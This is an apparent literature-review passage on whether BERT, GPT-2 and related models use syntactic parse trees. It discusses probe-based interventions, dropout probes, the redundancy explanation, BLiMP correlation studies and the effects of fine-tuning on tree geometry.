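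Most of Tucker and colleagues' effects also appeared in the early and middle layers, so this comparison is fairly favourable to their method. However, Canby and colleagues limited how much the gradient-based edits could change each number in a vector, whereas Tucker and colleagues did not. Changing a whole tree may also disturb more information than changing one noun from singular to plural.

More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of the sentences, but after an AlterRep edit to the last layer it almost always preferred the wrong one. A small effect may therefore mean that the edit was unreliable rather than that BERT makes little use of the property.

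### Parse states in GPT-2

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, used gradient-based edits to make GPT-2's vectors fit unfinished parse trees. The trees were unfinished because GPT-2 predicts each word from only the words before it.

The experiments used garden-path sentences such as "Even though the band left the party…". If the next words are "went on", "the party" is the subject of a new clause. Otherwise, it may be the object of "left".

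Their probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of words still waiting for links. At each step, the parser either links the top two words on the stack, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. Eisape and colleagues tested three ways of predicting these steps from GPT-2's vectors:

- The geometric probe uses Hewitt and Manning's linear maps. The closer the top two words are, the more likely it is to link them, and their depths determine the direction.
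- The multilayer probe passes the two words' vectors through a small non-linear network, without assuming any particular geometry.
- The third probe uses all the words so far and has no explicit stack.

Only edits made with the multilayer probe shifted GPT-2's predictions as expected. Editing the vectors to fit either reading made that reading's continuations more probable, such as "went on" for the new-clause reading. The effect was significant in several layers of both GPT-2 small and the much larger GPT-2 XL. It was most significant in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where the new-clause continuations became about eight times as probable. Eisape and colleagues also give this increase as 3 nats, but 3 nats is a factor of about 20, while a factor of 8 is 3 bits. They nevertheless describe the effects as "small in absolute terms".

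In both GPT-2 and BERT, edits made with a non-linear probe worked better than those made with a linear one. The difference was larger in GPT-2, where the geometric probe's edits did not change predictions in the expected way. GPT-2 therefore seems to use information about how to attach words, but this experiment provides no evidence that it uses linear distances to do so. The multilayer probe was also the more accurate parser, so probe quality may partly explain the difference in both studies.

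*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* describes the effects Tucker and colleagues found as not robust across models or probes. This is a fair summary of their results for question answering and depth. Eisape and colleagues' failed edits are another example of how much the effects depend on the probe.

### Interventions from 2026

Researchers have continued to edit syntactic information in language models, but the 2026 studies discussed here don't repeat Tucker and colleagues' test of tree distance in BERT.

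*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* is the closest in method, using a probe's geometry to steer Llama-3-8B. The model reads a description of how several entities are related, such as which object is to the left of which, and then answers a question about it. The researchers take the probe's typical arrow for a relation, convert it into a direction in the model's space, and add it to or subtract it from the vector of the correct answer. This shifted the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. The study compares adding the direction with subtracting it, but showing that the effect is specific to the probe's geometry would require a comparison with random directions. The relations also come from the text's meaning, not its parse trees.

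*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* studies syntax and replaces vectors inside the models, but it measures the effect on the probe's distances instead of on the words the models predict. It therefore cannot show whether the geometry affects the models' predictions.

Other studies look for directions that control the output without using a probe trained on parse trees. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) both use distributed alignment search. This method takes two sentences that differ in one respect and copies part of a vector from the first sentence into the second. Training finds the part, here a single direction, that when copied best changes the model's prediction for the second sentence to match the first.

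*Causal Drawbridges* studies syntactic islands, which are constructions from which certain questions are hard to form, as in "What did she buy bread and?" As a control, it trains a second direction on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped. Distributed alignment search is a more direct way to find directions that affect the output, because it selects them for that effect. But finding such directions doesn't show that they represent a parse tree. Tucker and colleagues' method starts from the tree, which makes an effect harder to find but more relevant to whether BERT uses the tree.

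*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) edits the encoding of verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one sentence structure more than another. Verb bias is a matter of degree, like the probe's distances. Language models, like people, tend to reuse a sentence structure that has just appeared, and editing the encoded bias predictably changed how strongly they did this.

If a model uses tree distance to find a verb's subject, later layers must also carry information from the subject to the verb. Attention heads, the separate units that carry out self-attention within a layer, are the obvious candidates. Timkey and Linzen (*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, 2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that tend to attend from verbs to their subjects. They forced these heads to attend only to "bed" in sentences such as "The flower by the bed is…", and measured whether GPT-2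 then gave a higher probability to continuations that suit a bed, such as "made", than to ones that suit a flower, such as "blooming".

On Timkey and Linzen's scale, 1 means GPT-2 treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject. Redirecting the heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Timkey and Linzen compared this with redirecting four random heads, in repeated samples of heads and sentences. For the selected pairs of continuations, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of samples. This is above their 5% threshold and too high to conclude that the subject–verb heads have a special role. When they considered all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of samples, which is below the threshold.

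They suggest that GPT-2 may also carry information about the subject by other routes. If BERT is similarly redundant, editing one representation of the tree could change its predictions only slightly, even if BERT uses syntax to make them.

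## Whether models fine-tuned for question answering and inference use the tree

BERT was originally trained to fill in masked words, but its users usually fine-tune it for another task. Tucker and colleagues therefore also ran their 2021 experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering. Editing the parse tree in its vectors did not change its answers in any consistent way. A year later, Tucker and four other researchers argued that this kind of failure could be due to the probes, and reported that edits made with a new kind of probe did change the answers.

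### The null result for question answering

The model had learned its task from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which each answer is a stretch of words from a passage. Tucker and colleagues used a program to generate sentences in which the parse determines where the answer starts. Of these, 192 had an ambiguous relative clause and 144 had an ambiguous prepositional phrase. The table gives an example of each, with tree distances that follow Universal Dependencies.

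| Sentence and question | Reading | Tree distances | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | The clause describes both groups | desperate–women 1, desperate–men 2 | The smart women and rich men |
| | The clause describes only the men | desperate–women 2, desperate–men 1 | Rich men |
| The man saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | The phrase modifies "saw" | telescope–man 2, telescope–boy 2 | The man |
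| | The phrase modifies "boy" | telescope–man 3, telescope–boy 1 | The boy |

Tucker and colleagues edited each sentence's vectors towards each of its two trees and measured the total probability that the answer started in the first noun phrase, such as "the smart women". If the model used the tree, this probability should rise after edits towards the first tree and fall after edits towards the second.

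Instead, the layer they edited mattered more than the tree they chose. This was true of the three-layer distance probe, which had worked best on masked words, and the other probes did no better. Yet all the probes recovered parse trees well from this model's vectors, and the edited vectors gave the intended trees. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned to use the syntactic information that the probes detect, but they admit that the experiment can't prove this.

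The sentences also made it hard for an edit to show an effect. In the relative-clause set, the model already gave a probability of roughly 90% to answers starting in the first noun phrase, which left little room for an edit to raise it. In the telescope sentences, tree distance doesn't always determine the answer. When the phrase modifies "saw", the man and the boy are equally far from the telescope, so choosing the closest noun in the tree wouldn't favor the man. Word meaning can also override the parse. In "The man buried the dog with the shovel", another sentence in the set, the man presumably has the shovel whichever way the sentence is parsed.

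### How a second copy could hide the effect

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker et al., July 2022) offers a different explanation for null results like this one. BERT might encode the tree twice, with the probe using one copy and BERT's later layers using the other.

Suppose a contextual vector consists of two numbers, (*z*, *z*), where *z* is 1 for one reading of an ambiguous sentence and −1 for the other. The model's later layers use only the first number to choose an answer. A linear probe predicts the reading as *w*₁ times the first number plus *w*₂ times the second. The prediction is always right if *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, so training could produce the weights (0, 1) as easily as (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5).

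Suppose the probe's weights are (0, 1), and a researcher wants to edit the vector (1, 1) so that the probe predicts −1. The probe's squared error is 4 and its gradient is (0, 4), because only the second number affects the prediction. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the vector to (1, 0.6), then (1, 0.28), and eventually (1, −1). The probe now predicts the other reading, but the model's answer hasn't changed.

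With the weights (0.5, 0.5), the gradient would have been (2, 2), so both numbers would have moved to −1 and the answer would have changed.

### Testing for redundancy

To check whether BERT stores syntax redundantly, the researchers split each word's 768-number vector from layer 4 into its first and last 384 numbers. They estimated how much information each half and the whole vector contained about the word's depth in the parse tree. The table gives the estimates in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) for three versions of BERT-base.

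| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the two halves of the masked-word model's vectors were independent, the whole vectors would contain at least 2.2 + 2.6 = 4.8 nats of information about depth. The estimate for the whole vectors is 2.7 nats, so at least some of this information appears in both halves.

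The method estimates information by training a neural network to maximize a lower bound on it. The bound could be too low for the whole vector, which would make the halves look more redundant than they are. But this can't explain the entire gap, because the vector can't contain more information about depth than there is uncertainty about depth. An uncertainty of 4.8 nats would require more than 120 possible depths, and the trees of newspaper sentences have far fewer levels.

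If anything, the estimates look too high. Even 2.8 nats corresponds to about 16 equally likely depths, while most real words fall at far fewer depths. A flexible network can overestimate information when scored on its own training sentences, and the paper mentions no separate test sentences for this estimate.

A more serious limitation is that redundancy in this sense is almost guaranteed. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, a contextual vector contains all the information about the parse that the sentence does, as long as no two vectors are exactly the same. Vectors of 384 numbers are almost as certain to meet that condition as vectors of 768, so each half should contain all the information about depth, even in a network with random weights. The test also concerns depth, not the distances between words that the 2021 study had found to matter. And an edit would fail if the probe and BERT's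 later layers relied on different copies, but the test can't show that they do.

BERT's own training is a separate reason to expect some redundancy, though. Its developers used dropout, and a network trained with dropout does better if it doesn't depend on any single number.

### Probes trained with dropout

The proposed solution was to apply dropout to the probe as well. A *dropout probe* is trained on vectors with a new random selection of their numbers missing for each batch of sentences. A probe that relied on only one copy of the tree would fail whenever that copy was missing, so training pushes it to use every copy.

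In the two-number example, suppose that dropout removes each number half the time and doubles the ones it keeps, so that the average stays the same. A probe with weights (0, 1) then predicts either 0 or 2*z*, and its average squared error is 1. With weights (0.5, 0.5) it is sometimes exactly right, and the error falls to 0.5. The lowest possible error is 0.33, at weights of (1/3, 1/3). Training therefore produces a probe that uses both numbers equally, so an edit made with it changes the number that the model uses.

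For each layer of BERT-base, the researchers trained three-layer non-linear distance and depth probes. They varied the dropout rate, the proportion of the vector removed, from 0 to 0.9, and trained five versions of each probe from different random starting points. They switched dropout off when editing the vectors. They stopped editing when the probe's loss reached a chosen value, rather than continuing for as long as it improved, as in 2021. This let them compare weaker and stronger edits.

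### Masked words and questions

When BERT predicted masked words, the probes without dropout gave the same result as in 2021. Edits to distances changed BERT's predictions, and edits to depths had little or no effect. With a dropout rate of 0.4, both kinds of edit changed the predictions, though depth edits still had smaller effects. Editing the vectors of "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall" to fit the plural reading made plural verbs more probable than editing them to fit the singular reading did.

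Depth edits worked in these sentences, which is a little surprising because depth is a poor guide here to whether the two nouns form one subject. BERT may combine depth with other cues, or the dropout probe may have changed information that is only correlated with depth.

The question-answering model was a BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset. The researchers tested it on three sets of ambiguous sentences:

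| Ambiguity | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 256 | I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall? |
| Relative clause | 192 | The women and the men who were desperate bribed the politician. Who was desperate? |
| Prepositional phrase | 256 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? |

This time the answers changed in the expected direction in all three sets. The effect was largest for coordination. When the researchers edited layer 2 in these sentences using distance probes, the choice of tree shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2% without dropout and by about 20% with a dropout rate of 0.5. In all three sets, depth probes trained with any amount of dropout had larger average effects than those trained without it.

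*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* presents this as evidence that question-answering models do use syntax, contrary to the earlier finding. However, the two studies differ in more than dropout. The 2021 model had 24 layers instead of 12 and was fine-tuned on a different dataset. The 2021 study also had no coordination questions, and the two constructions it included had the smaller effects in the 2022 study.

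The researchers also trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Even without dropout, their distance probe had a small effect on answers about coordination, and this effect shrank when they stopped training after 30 passes. Part of the change since 2021 may therefore come from better-trained probes. The 2022 study's comparison of probes with and without dropout is more informative because it keeps the model, sentences and training procedure the same.

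The averages and error bars also summarise only five training runs of each probe. They show that the result doesn't depend on a single run. But a few templates generated all the sentences, so the error bars don't show how the result would vary with new vocabulary or sentence patterns.

### Supplying the correct tree

If the question-answering model uses the parse tree, then giving it the right tree should help when it would otherwise misread a sentence. The researchers tested this on 288 prompts like these two:

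- "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"
- "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?"

Only the verb shows what the relative clause describes. In the first sentence, the clause describes the cabinet, so "cabinet" is one link from "green" in the tree and "keys" is two links away. In the second, these distances are reversed. The researchers used distance probes to edit the sentence's vectors at layer 4 to fit the correct tree, then ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors.

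The edits raised the model's F1, a score that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Edits made using probes with more dropout usually raised it further. Because nobody retrained the model, the improvement must come from how its later layers respond to the edited vectors.

The researchers had chosen layer 4 using a separate validation set with different nouns, verbs and adjectives. The table shows the exact scores they list for layer 4 on that set. A lower target loss means the edit continued until the probe's output was closer to the correct tree.

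| Dropout rate | F1, target loss 0.05 | F1, target loss 0.3 | Exact answers, target loss 0.05 | Exact answers, target loss 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| 0.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 60.9 |
| 0.2 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| 0.3 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

All four columns are percentages. The differences between probes are small. The exact-answer scores are consistent with a validation set of 64 prompts. If that is its size, the best score with dropout (65.6) reflects only two more correct answers than the best without it (62.5). The list has no score for the unedited model, so we can't tell from it how much the correct tree helped.

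A stronger edit isn't always better. At a dropout rate of 0.3, editing until the loss reached 0.05 gave an F1 of 67.2, compared with 75.8 when editing stopped at a loss of 0.3. The probes with the most dropout also did worse at the lowest target losses on the 288 main prompts. The researchers suspect that these edits produced vectors unlike any the model normally encounters.

The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had also supplied the wrong tree. If F1 had then fallen, they could have ruled out other explanations for why the edits helped, such as that they made the relative clause stand out more. The three ambiguous sets do compare opposite trees, but in those sentences neither answer is wrong.

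### The right copy or a broader edit

Probes with dropout had a larger effect on BERT's output even though they were worse at parsing. In the 2022 tests, distance probes with dropout had a lower distance Spearman than those without, and depth probes with dropout found the root less often. This fits the redundancy explanation, because a probe that has to use every copy can't rely on only the clearest one. In the two-number example, the dropout probe predicts only two-thirds of the correct value once dropout is off, although it is the only trained probe that edits both copies reliably.

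The same results could also occur because dropout probes change more of the vector, including information that isn't about the tree. The researchers argue that a probe that uses all the information relevant to syntax must also use whatever the model uses. But such a probe would also use a word's part of speech and grammatical number, which help predict its place in the tree, and perhaps its meaning. Changing all of this could change the model's answer even if the model doesn't use tree distance.

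Edits made with dropout probes may also be larger. To make the probe with weights (1/3, 1/3) predict −1, gradient descent has to move the vector from (1, 1) to (−1.5, −1.5), beyond the values it would have in any real sentence. This edit is about 3.5 long, compared with 2 for the probe that uses one copy. Real probes have non-linear layers that may correct for this, so the example shows only that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal edits.

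As in the 2021 study, comparing edits towards opposite trees largely controls for general damage. It doesn't control for changes to related information, because one edit might make "men" look more like a subject and the other might make it look more like an object.

Separate probes that check what else an edit changed would help decide between the explanations. Canby and colleagues used such checks on BERT-base, though they studied whether a subject was singular or plural rather than parse trees, and did so without dropout. As they allowed larger gradient-based edits, the edits changed the subject's number more completely but also disturbed the other noun's number more. In the last layer, the edits that most damaged BERT's choice of verb were larger than those that best balanced changing the subject's number against preserving the other noun's. A larger effect on the output is therefore not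 evidence of a more accurate edit.

Their results are more favorable for edits in the lower layers. Gradient-based edits at layer 4 had the best balance of all the methods and layers they tested, and layer 4 is also where the 2022 study supplied the correct trees. But that balance might not hold for dropout probes or for changes to a whole tree.

The 2022 study does not report two experiments that would test the redundancy explanation directly. One would edit the vectors with an ordinary probe and then train a new probe on the result. If the new probe still found the old tree, the first probe had missed a copy of it. The other would compare probes trained with and without dropout, using edits of equal size. If the dropout probes still had a larger effect, edit size could not explain the difference.

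Information could also survive outside the edited sentence. BERT processes the question together with the passage, so by layer 4 the question's vectors may already reflect how the earlier layers interpreted the ambiguous sentence. The researchers edited only the ambiguous sentence's vectors. Dropout can help a probe find copies of the information within those vectors, but not in the vectors of other words.

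### Models fine-tuned for inference

The researchers ran the same kind of experiment on two models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the first on the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI), and it scored 86% on test examples. Models can often do well on such data by using shortcuts, such as answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. They therefore trained the second model on MNLI plus HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of examples designed to defeat these shortcuts. It scored 93% on its test set.

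One test used ambiguous prompts. For example, the models had to judge whether "The keys are green" follows from "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green." It follows only if the relative clause describes the keys rather than the cabinets. Both models answered "entailment" every time. Edits made with distance probes, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, never changed the probability of any answer by more than 1%.

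The second test used 486 prompts from HANS, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced." The model trained only on MNLI answered "entailment" to all of them and was right half the time. The model trained on both MNLI and HANS was right 99% of the time. Editing the first sentence's vectors to fit the correct tree did not significantly change either score.

The researchers found no evidence that either model uses syntax, and they suggest that adding HANS to the training data may not be enough to make a model use it. For the model trained only on MNLI, the conclusion is plausible even without the edits, because it gives the same answer whether or not "the actor" is the subject of "danced" and so is evidently not using the tree to answer.

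That constant answer also makes the edits a weak test. Suppose the model gives "entailment" odds of 3,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. An edit that cut the odds by a factor of 20 would leave them at 150 to 1, or 99.34%, lowering the probability by less than one percentage point. If the model had started at even odds, the same edit would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 5%. So even if no probability changed by more than 1%, the edits could have had a large effect on a very confident model. Measuring changes in the odds would have been more sensitive.

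The model trained on HANS does distinguish "The doctor near the actor danced" from sentences in which the actor dances, but the second test could hardly have shown how. The model was already 99% accurate, with only about five of 486 answers wrong, so supplying the correct tree could raise its score by at most a point. And if its vectors already encoded the correct tree, the edits would barely have changed them.

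A better test would supply the wrong tree. In the correct one, "danced" is one link from "doctor" and two from "actor". If the researchers swapped these distances and the model began to answer "entailment", that would be evidence that it used them. If it still gave the correct answer, it might have learned HANS's sentence patterns, for example that the noun in question comes after "near". Its constant answer to the ambiguous prompts fits this second possibility, since those prompts follow a different pattern.

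### Later tests

Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no replication of the dropout-probe results on question answering, and no later study that edits parse trees in a fine-tuned BERT. The closest later work is on language models that predict the next word and were not fine-tuned for question answering.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied two autoregressive models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used the beginnings of garden-path sentences, such as "After the politician signed the bill". The bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but it is the subject of a new clause if the next word is "was".

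Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders instead of training a probe on parse trees. These networks rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference between the two continuations. In Pythia-70m, some of the most influential features responded to grammatical roles, such as the subject of an embedded clause, and others to individual words.

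They then asked the models follow-up questions about the sentences and found that the models did not reuse these features in their answers. A model can therefore rely on syntactic features to predict the next word without relying on them to answer a question. This makes the 2021 result from Tucker and colleagues easier to believe, since they found effects on the prediction of masked words but not on question answering.

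However, Hanna and Mueller's result has the same weakness as that null result, because the models might answer using features that the analysis missed. The selected features would score 1 if they fully accounted for the model's preference between continuations, but Pythia-70m's scored 0.20 on one type of sentence and 3.48 on another. Hanna and Mueller accept that scores this far from 1 mean important features are missing.

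If a fine-tuned model doesn't use the tree, its vectors might still contain one left over from pretraining, since fine-tuning doesn't specifically train the model to erase it. Timkey and Linzen raise a similar possibility for GPT-2, as an alternative to redundancy, that the attention heads linking verbs to their subjects may have mattered more earlier in training and persisted after the model came to rely on them less. They couldn't test this because GPT-2's developers never released versions from earlier in its training. With BERT, researchers could repeat the same edits at intervals during fine-tuning and see whether the edits stop changing the answers before probes stop finding the tree.

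## Whether better tree geometry goes with better performance

Few studies edit a model's vectors to see how its output changes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in BERT and other transformers and found interventions in only 19%. Correlations are easier to study. If models rely on the parse trees in their vectors, models with more accurate trees should handle grammar better, and training that damages or improves the trees should affect what a model can do.

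Tree scores and grammar scores can rise together across models even if no model uses the tree. Larger models trained on more text tend to predict words better and to have vectors from which a probe can recover many properties more accurately. Graichen and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of grammatical test usually did well on the others, so general quality probably explains much of the variation in grammar scores.

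A missing correlation doesn't show that models ignore the tree either. Suppose three models choose verb forms by tree distance, and their vectors always place the subject one link from its verb. Their UUAS might still be 70, 75 and 80 because they differ on links that don't matter for agreement. UUAS then wouldn't predict how well they handle agreement, even though all three use the tree to do so. An intervention avoids both problems because it changes the tree within a single model.

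### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

Manning, who developed the structural probe with Hewitt, co-wrote the largest study of this question, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. The researchers compared probe scores with accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
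- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun, "vase", would get it wrong. For models that fill gaps, the researchers scored each sentence by masking each token in turn and adding up the log probabilities the model gave the original tokens.

The 32 models had up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one of them, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama, read from left to right, and four were versions of T5, which reads in both directions but writes from left to right. The other seven were relatives of BERT, but not BERT itself: two versions of RoBERTa, two of DeBERTa and three of ELECTRA.

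The researchers trained the structural probe, the orthogonal probe and a head-word probe on Penn Treebank sentences that software had parsed into Universal Dependencies trees. The head-word probe predicts each word's head, so it has to get the direction of links right. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's context-free vector from its contextual vector. They parsed BLiMP's grammatical sentences with each model's trained probes and tested whether more accurate parses went with more correct choices.

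| Sentence pairs | Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| All of BLiMP | Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| All of BLiMP | Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Structural | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Orthogonal | −0.119 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Head-word | −0.205 | 1.0 | 0.041 |
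| Anaphor agreement | Structural | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Anaphor agreement | Orthogonal | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.364 |
| Anaphor agreement | Head-word | 0.102 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher is on average 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. Adjusted R² estimates the share of the variation between models that the probe score explains, and it can fall slightly below zero. The *p*-values for the two kinds of agreement are corrected for testing 13 grammatical phenomena.

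Anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" rather than "herself", was the only phenomenon for which any syntactic probe's scores significantly predicted accuracy. The researchers doubt that even this result reflects syntax, because a control probe unrelated to parse trees also gave a significant result. They trained the control to predict how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors, and its scores significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.30. They conclude that probe accuracy has "no convincing predictive power" for grammatical performance.

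### What the missing correlation rules out

The result for BLiMP as a whole is consistent with a moderate relationship. The structural probe's adjusted R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.57 across 32 models. This interval is too narrow because it assumes the models are independent, but they include four versions of GPT-2 and four of Pythia.

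The result for subject–verb agreement is stronger evidence against a positive link, because tree distance should help most on that task. The correlation is about −0.20, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.16, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

However, mixing model types may have hidden a relationship. In left-to-right models, the subject's vector can't reflect a verb that comes later, so a probe might miss the link between them even if the model later predicts the right verb form. UUAS scores for GPT-2 and RoBERTa may therefore not be comparable, and the seven relatives of BERT are too few to test separately.

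For two difficult sets of agreement pairs and two sets of pairs about questions, the researchers also checked whether the structural probe found the link that should decide each pair, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

That looks like chance, but the match rate depends heavily on how often the model and the probe are each right. Suppose the model gets 90% of the pairs right and the probe finds the link in 50% of them. The match rate must then be between 40% and 60%, however closely the two are related. A more informative test would compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the other pairs.

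The researchers made a similar comparison using whole trees. For each model and each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they tested whether UUAS was higher for sentences from the pairs the model got right. It was significantly higher for at least five models in only 8 sets, and for none in 41 sets. A program generated each set from templates, so the sentences within a set have similar trees, and their UUAS may have varied too little for the test to detect a difference.

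If the relationship is absent, the probes may be missing the structure that the models use. All the probes here are linear, and Tucker and colleagues' edits worked better with non-linear ones. Or the models may solve the pairs without a tree. A rule that copied the number of the first noun would choose "aggravate" in the example. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers did not intervene on the models' vectors. Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no newer study that compares probe scores with grammatical performance across models.

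BLiMP is also an imperfect measure of what models can do. Graichen and colleagues point out that it covers only contrasts that can be shown with a pair of similar sentences, and that its overall score weights these contrasts equally even though they differ greatly in difficulty. They found 11 papers that report a separate score for each phenomenon. Across the models in those papers, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that depend more on meaning.

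### When the tree takes shape in BERT

*Derivational Probing* compares sentences within BERT-base and BERT-large, so differences in quality between models can't explain its results. The researchers measured at which layers different parts of the tree appear, separating links between the main verb and its direct dependents from links inside phrases. In "The dog near the cats barks", only dog–barks is a main-verb link, and the other four links are inside the subject phrase.

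They trained a structural probe for each layer, using a weighted average of that layer's vectors and those of all the layers below it. They summarised the results for each group of links with its expected layer, an average of the layer numbers in which each layer counts in proportion to how much it raises UUAS:

expected layer = Σ (layer number × gain in UUAS at that layer) / total gain in UUAS

For example, if UUAS for a group of links were 20 at layer 0, 50 at layer 1 and 80 from layer 2 onwards, the expected layer would be (1 × 30 + 2 × 30)/60 = 1.5.

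The researchers tested four common types of single-clause sentence from Wikipedia. In all four types and both sizes of BERT, the main-verb links had the highest expected layer. They conclude that BERT builds the tree from the bottom up, starting with the phrases and then joining them to the verb. In GPT-2, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same layers.

Word distance might also explain the order. Links inside phrases usually join words that are close together, whereas a phrase like "near the cats" can come between a subject and its verb. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes on deeper layers were more likely to recover links between distant words. BERT may therefore be connecting nearby words before distant ones, whatever their place in the tree. Comparing main-verb links and phrase links of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

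To test whether timing matters for performance, the researchers gave both models 1,000 agreement pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base, the main-verb links tended to appear earlier when the model failed than when it succeeded, but in BERT-large they appeared later. The researchers suggest that BERT works best when it connects the subject to the verb neither too early nor too late.

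This evidence is weak because the two models had only 16 and 17 failures, and the effect goes in opposite directions between them. The error bars show variation across five training runs of the probe, not across different sentences.

The explanation that BERT connects the verb to the wrong noun also can't account for the researchers' examples of the failures. These are "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" for BERT-base and "The senators behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" for BERT-large. Both nouns in each sentence are plural, so "avoid" is correct whichever one BERT treats as the subject. The test adds up scores for every word in the sentence, so the errors may not come from BERT's prediction of the verb.

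### What fine-tuning does to the tree

Another way to look for a relationship is to follow one model as it learns a task. Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks. They saved 30 versions of the model along the way and trained structural probes on layer 7 of each. They expected the tree to persist when the task benefits from syntax and to fade when it doesn't.

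They plot the changes in UUAS but give a number for only one, the early fall in semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom). The last column gives the model's final score on the task itself, as a percentage.

| Task | Change in UUAS | Final task score |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Large fall throughout | 97 |
| Phrase-structure parsing | Large early rise, then steady | 90 |
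| Dependency parsing, Penn Treebank | Largest early rise, then steady | 94 |
| Dependency parsing, English Universal Dependencies | Initial fall, then large rise | 90 |
| Dependency parsing, seven languages | Large early rise, then steady | 87 |
| Semantic role labelling | Early fall of about 12 points, then further decline | 82 |
| Question answering | Gradual fall | 88 |
| Paraphrase identification | Small, gradual fall | 90 |

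Training the model to produce parse trees unsurprisingly improved the tree. In the other tasks, performance rose while the tree's accuracy (UUAS) fell, at least in layer 7. For example, the question-answering model's F1 rose from 73 at the first saved version to 88 at the last.

Distance Spearman stayed fairly stable in question answering, paraphrase identification and semantic role labelling. The tree's overall layout seems to have survived, though the probe found fewer individual links. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues take this stability as a sign that syntax matters for tasks about meaning.

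That conclusion is doubtful. Fine-tuning may preserve whatever doesn't interfere with the task, so a tree can remain without being useful. Semantic role labelling is also an odd exception, because systems for it traditionally relied on parse trees, yet it had the largest drop in UUAS of the three tasks. On the other hand, a drop in UUAS at layer 7 doesn't show that the model stopped using the tree, which could have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe recovers less well.

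Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, tested what happens when syntax can't help. They continued BERT's gap-filling training on text whose words they had shuffled, either within sentences or within whole paragraphs. A model can still use the other words to guess a missing one, but not their order.

After only 250 training steps, structural probes found noticeably less accurate trees in ordinary sentences, but the scores stayed well above those for GloVe's context-free vectors. Gauthier and Levy conclude that BERT had lost much but not all of its syntactic information. Vigneaux and colleagues' probe did no better than guessing on a RoBERTa model trained from the start only on shuffled sentences, so the syntactic information remaining in Gauthier and Levy's models probably came from BERT's original training.

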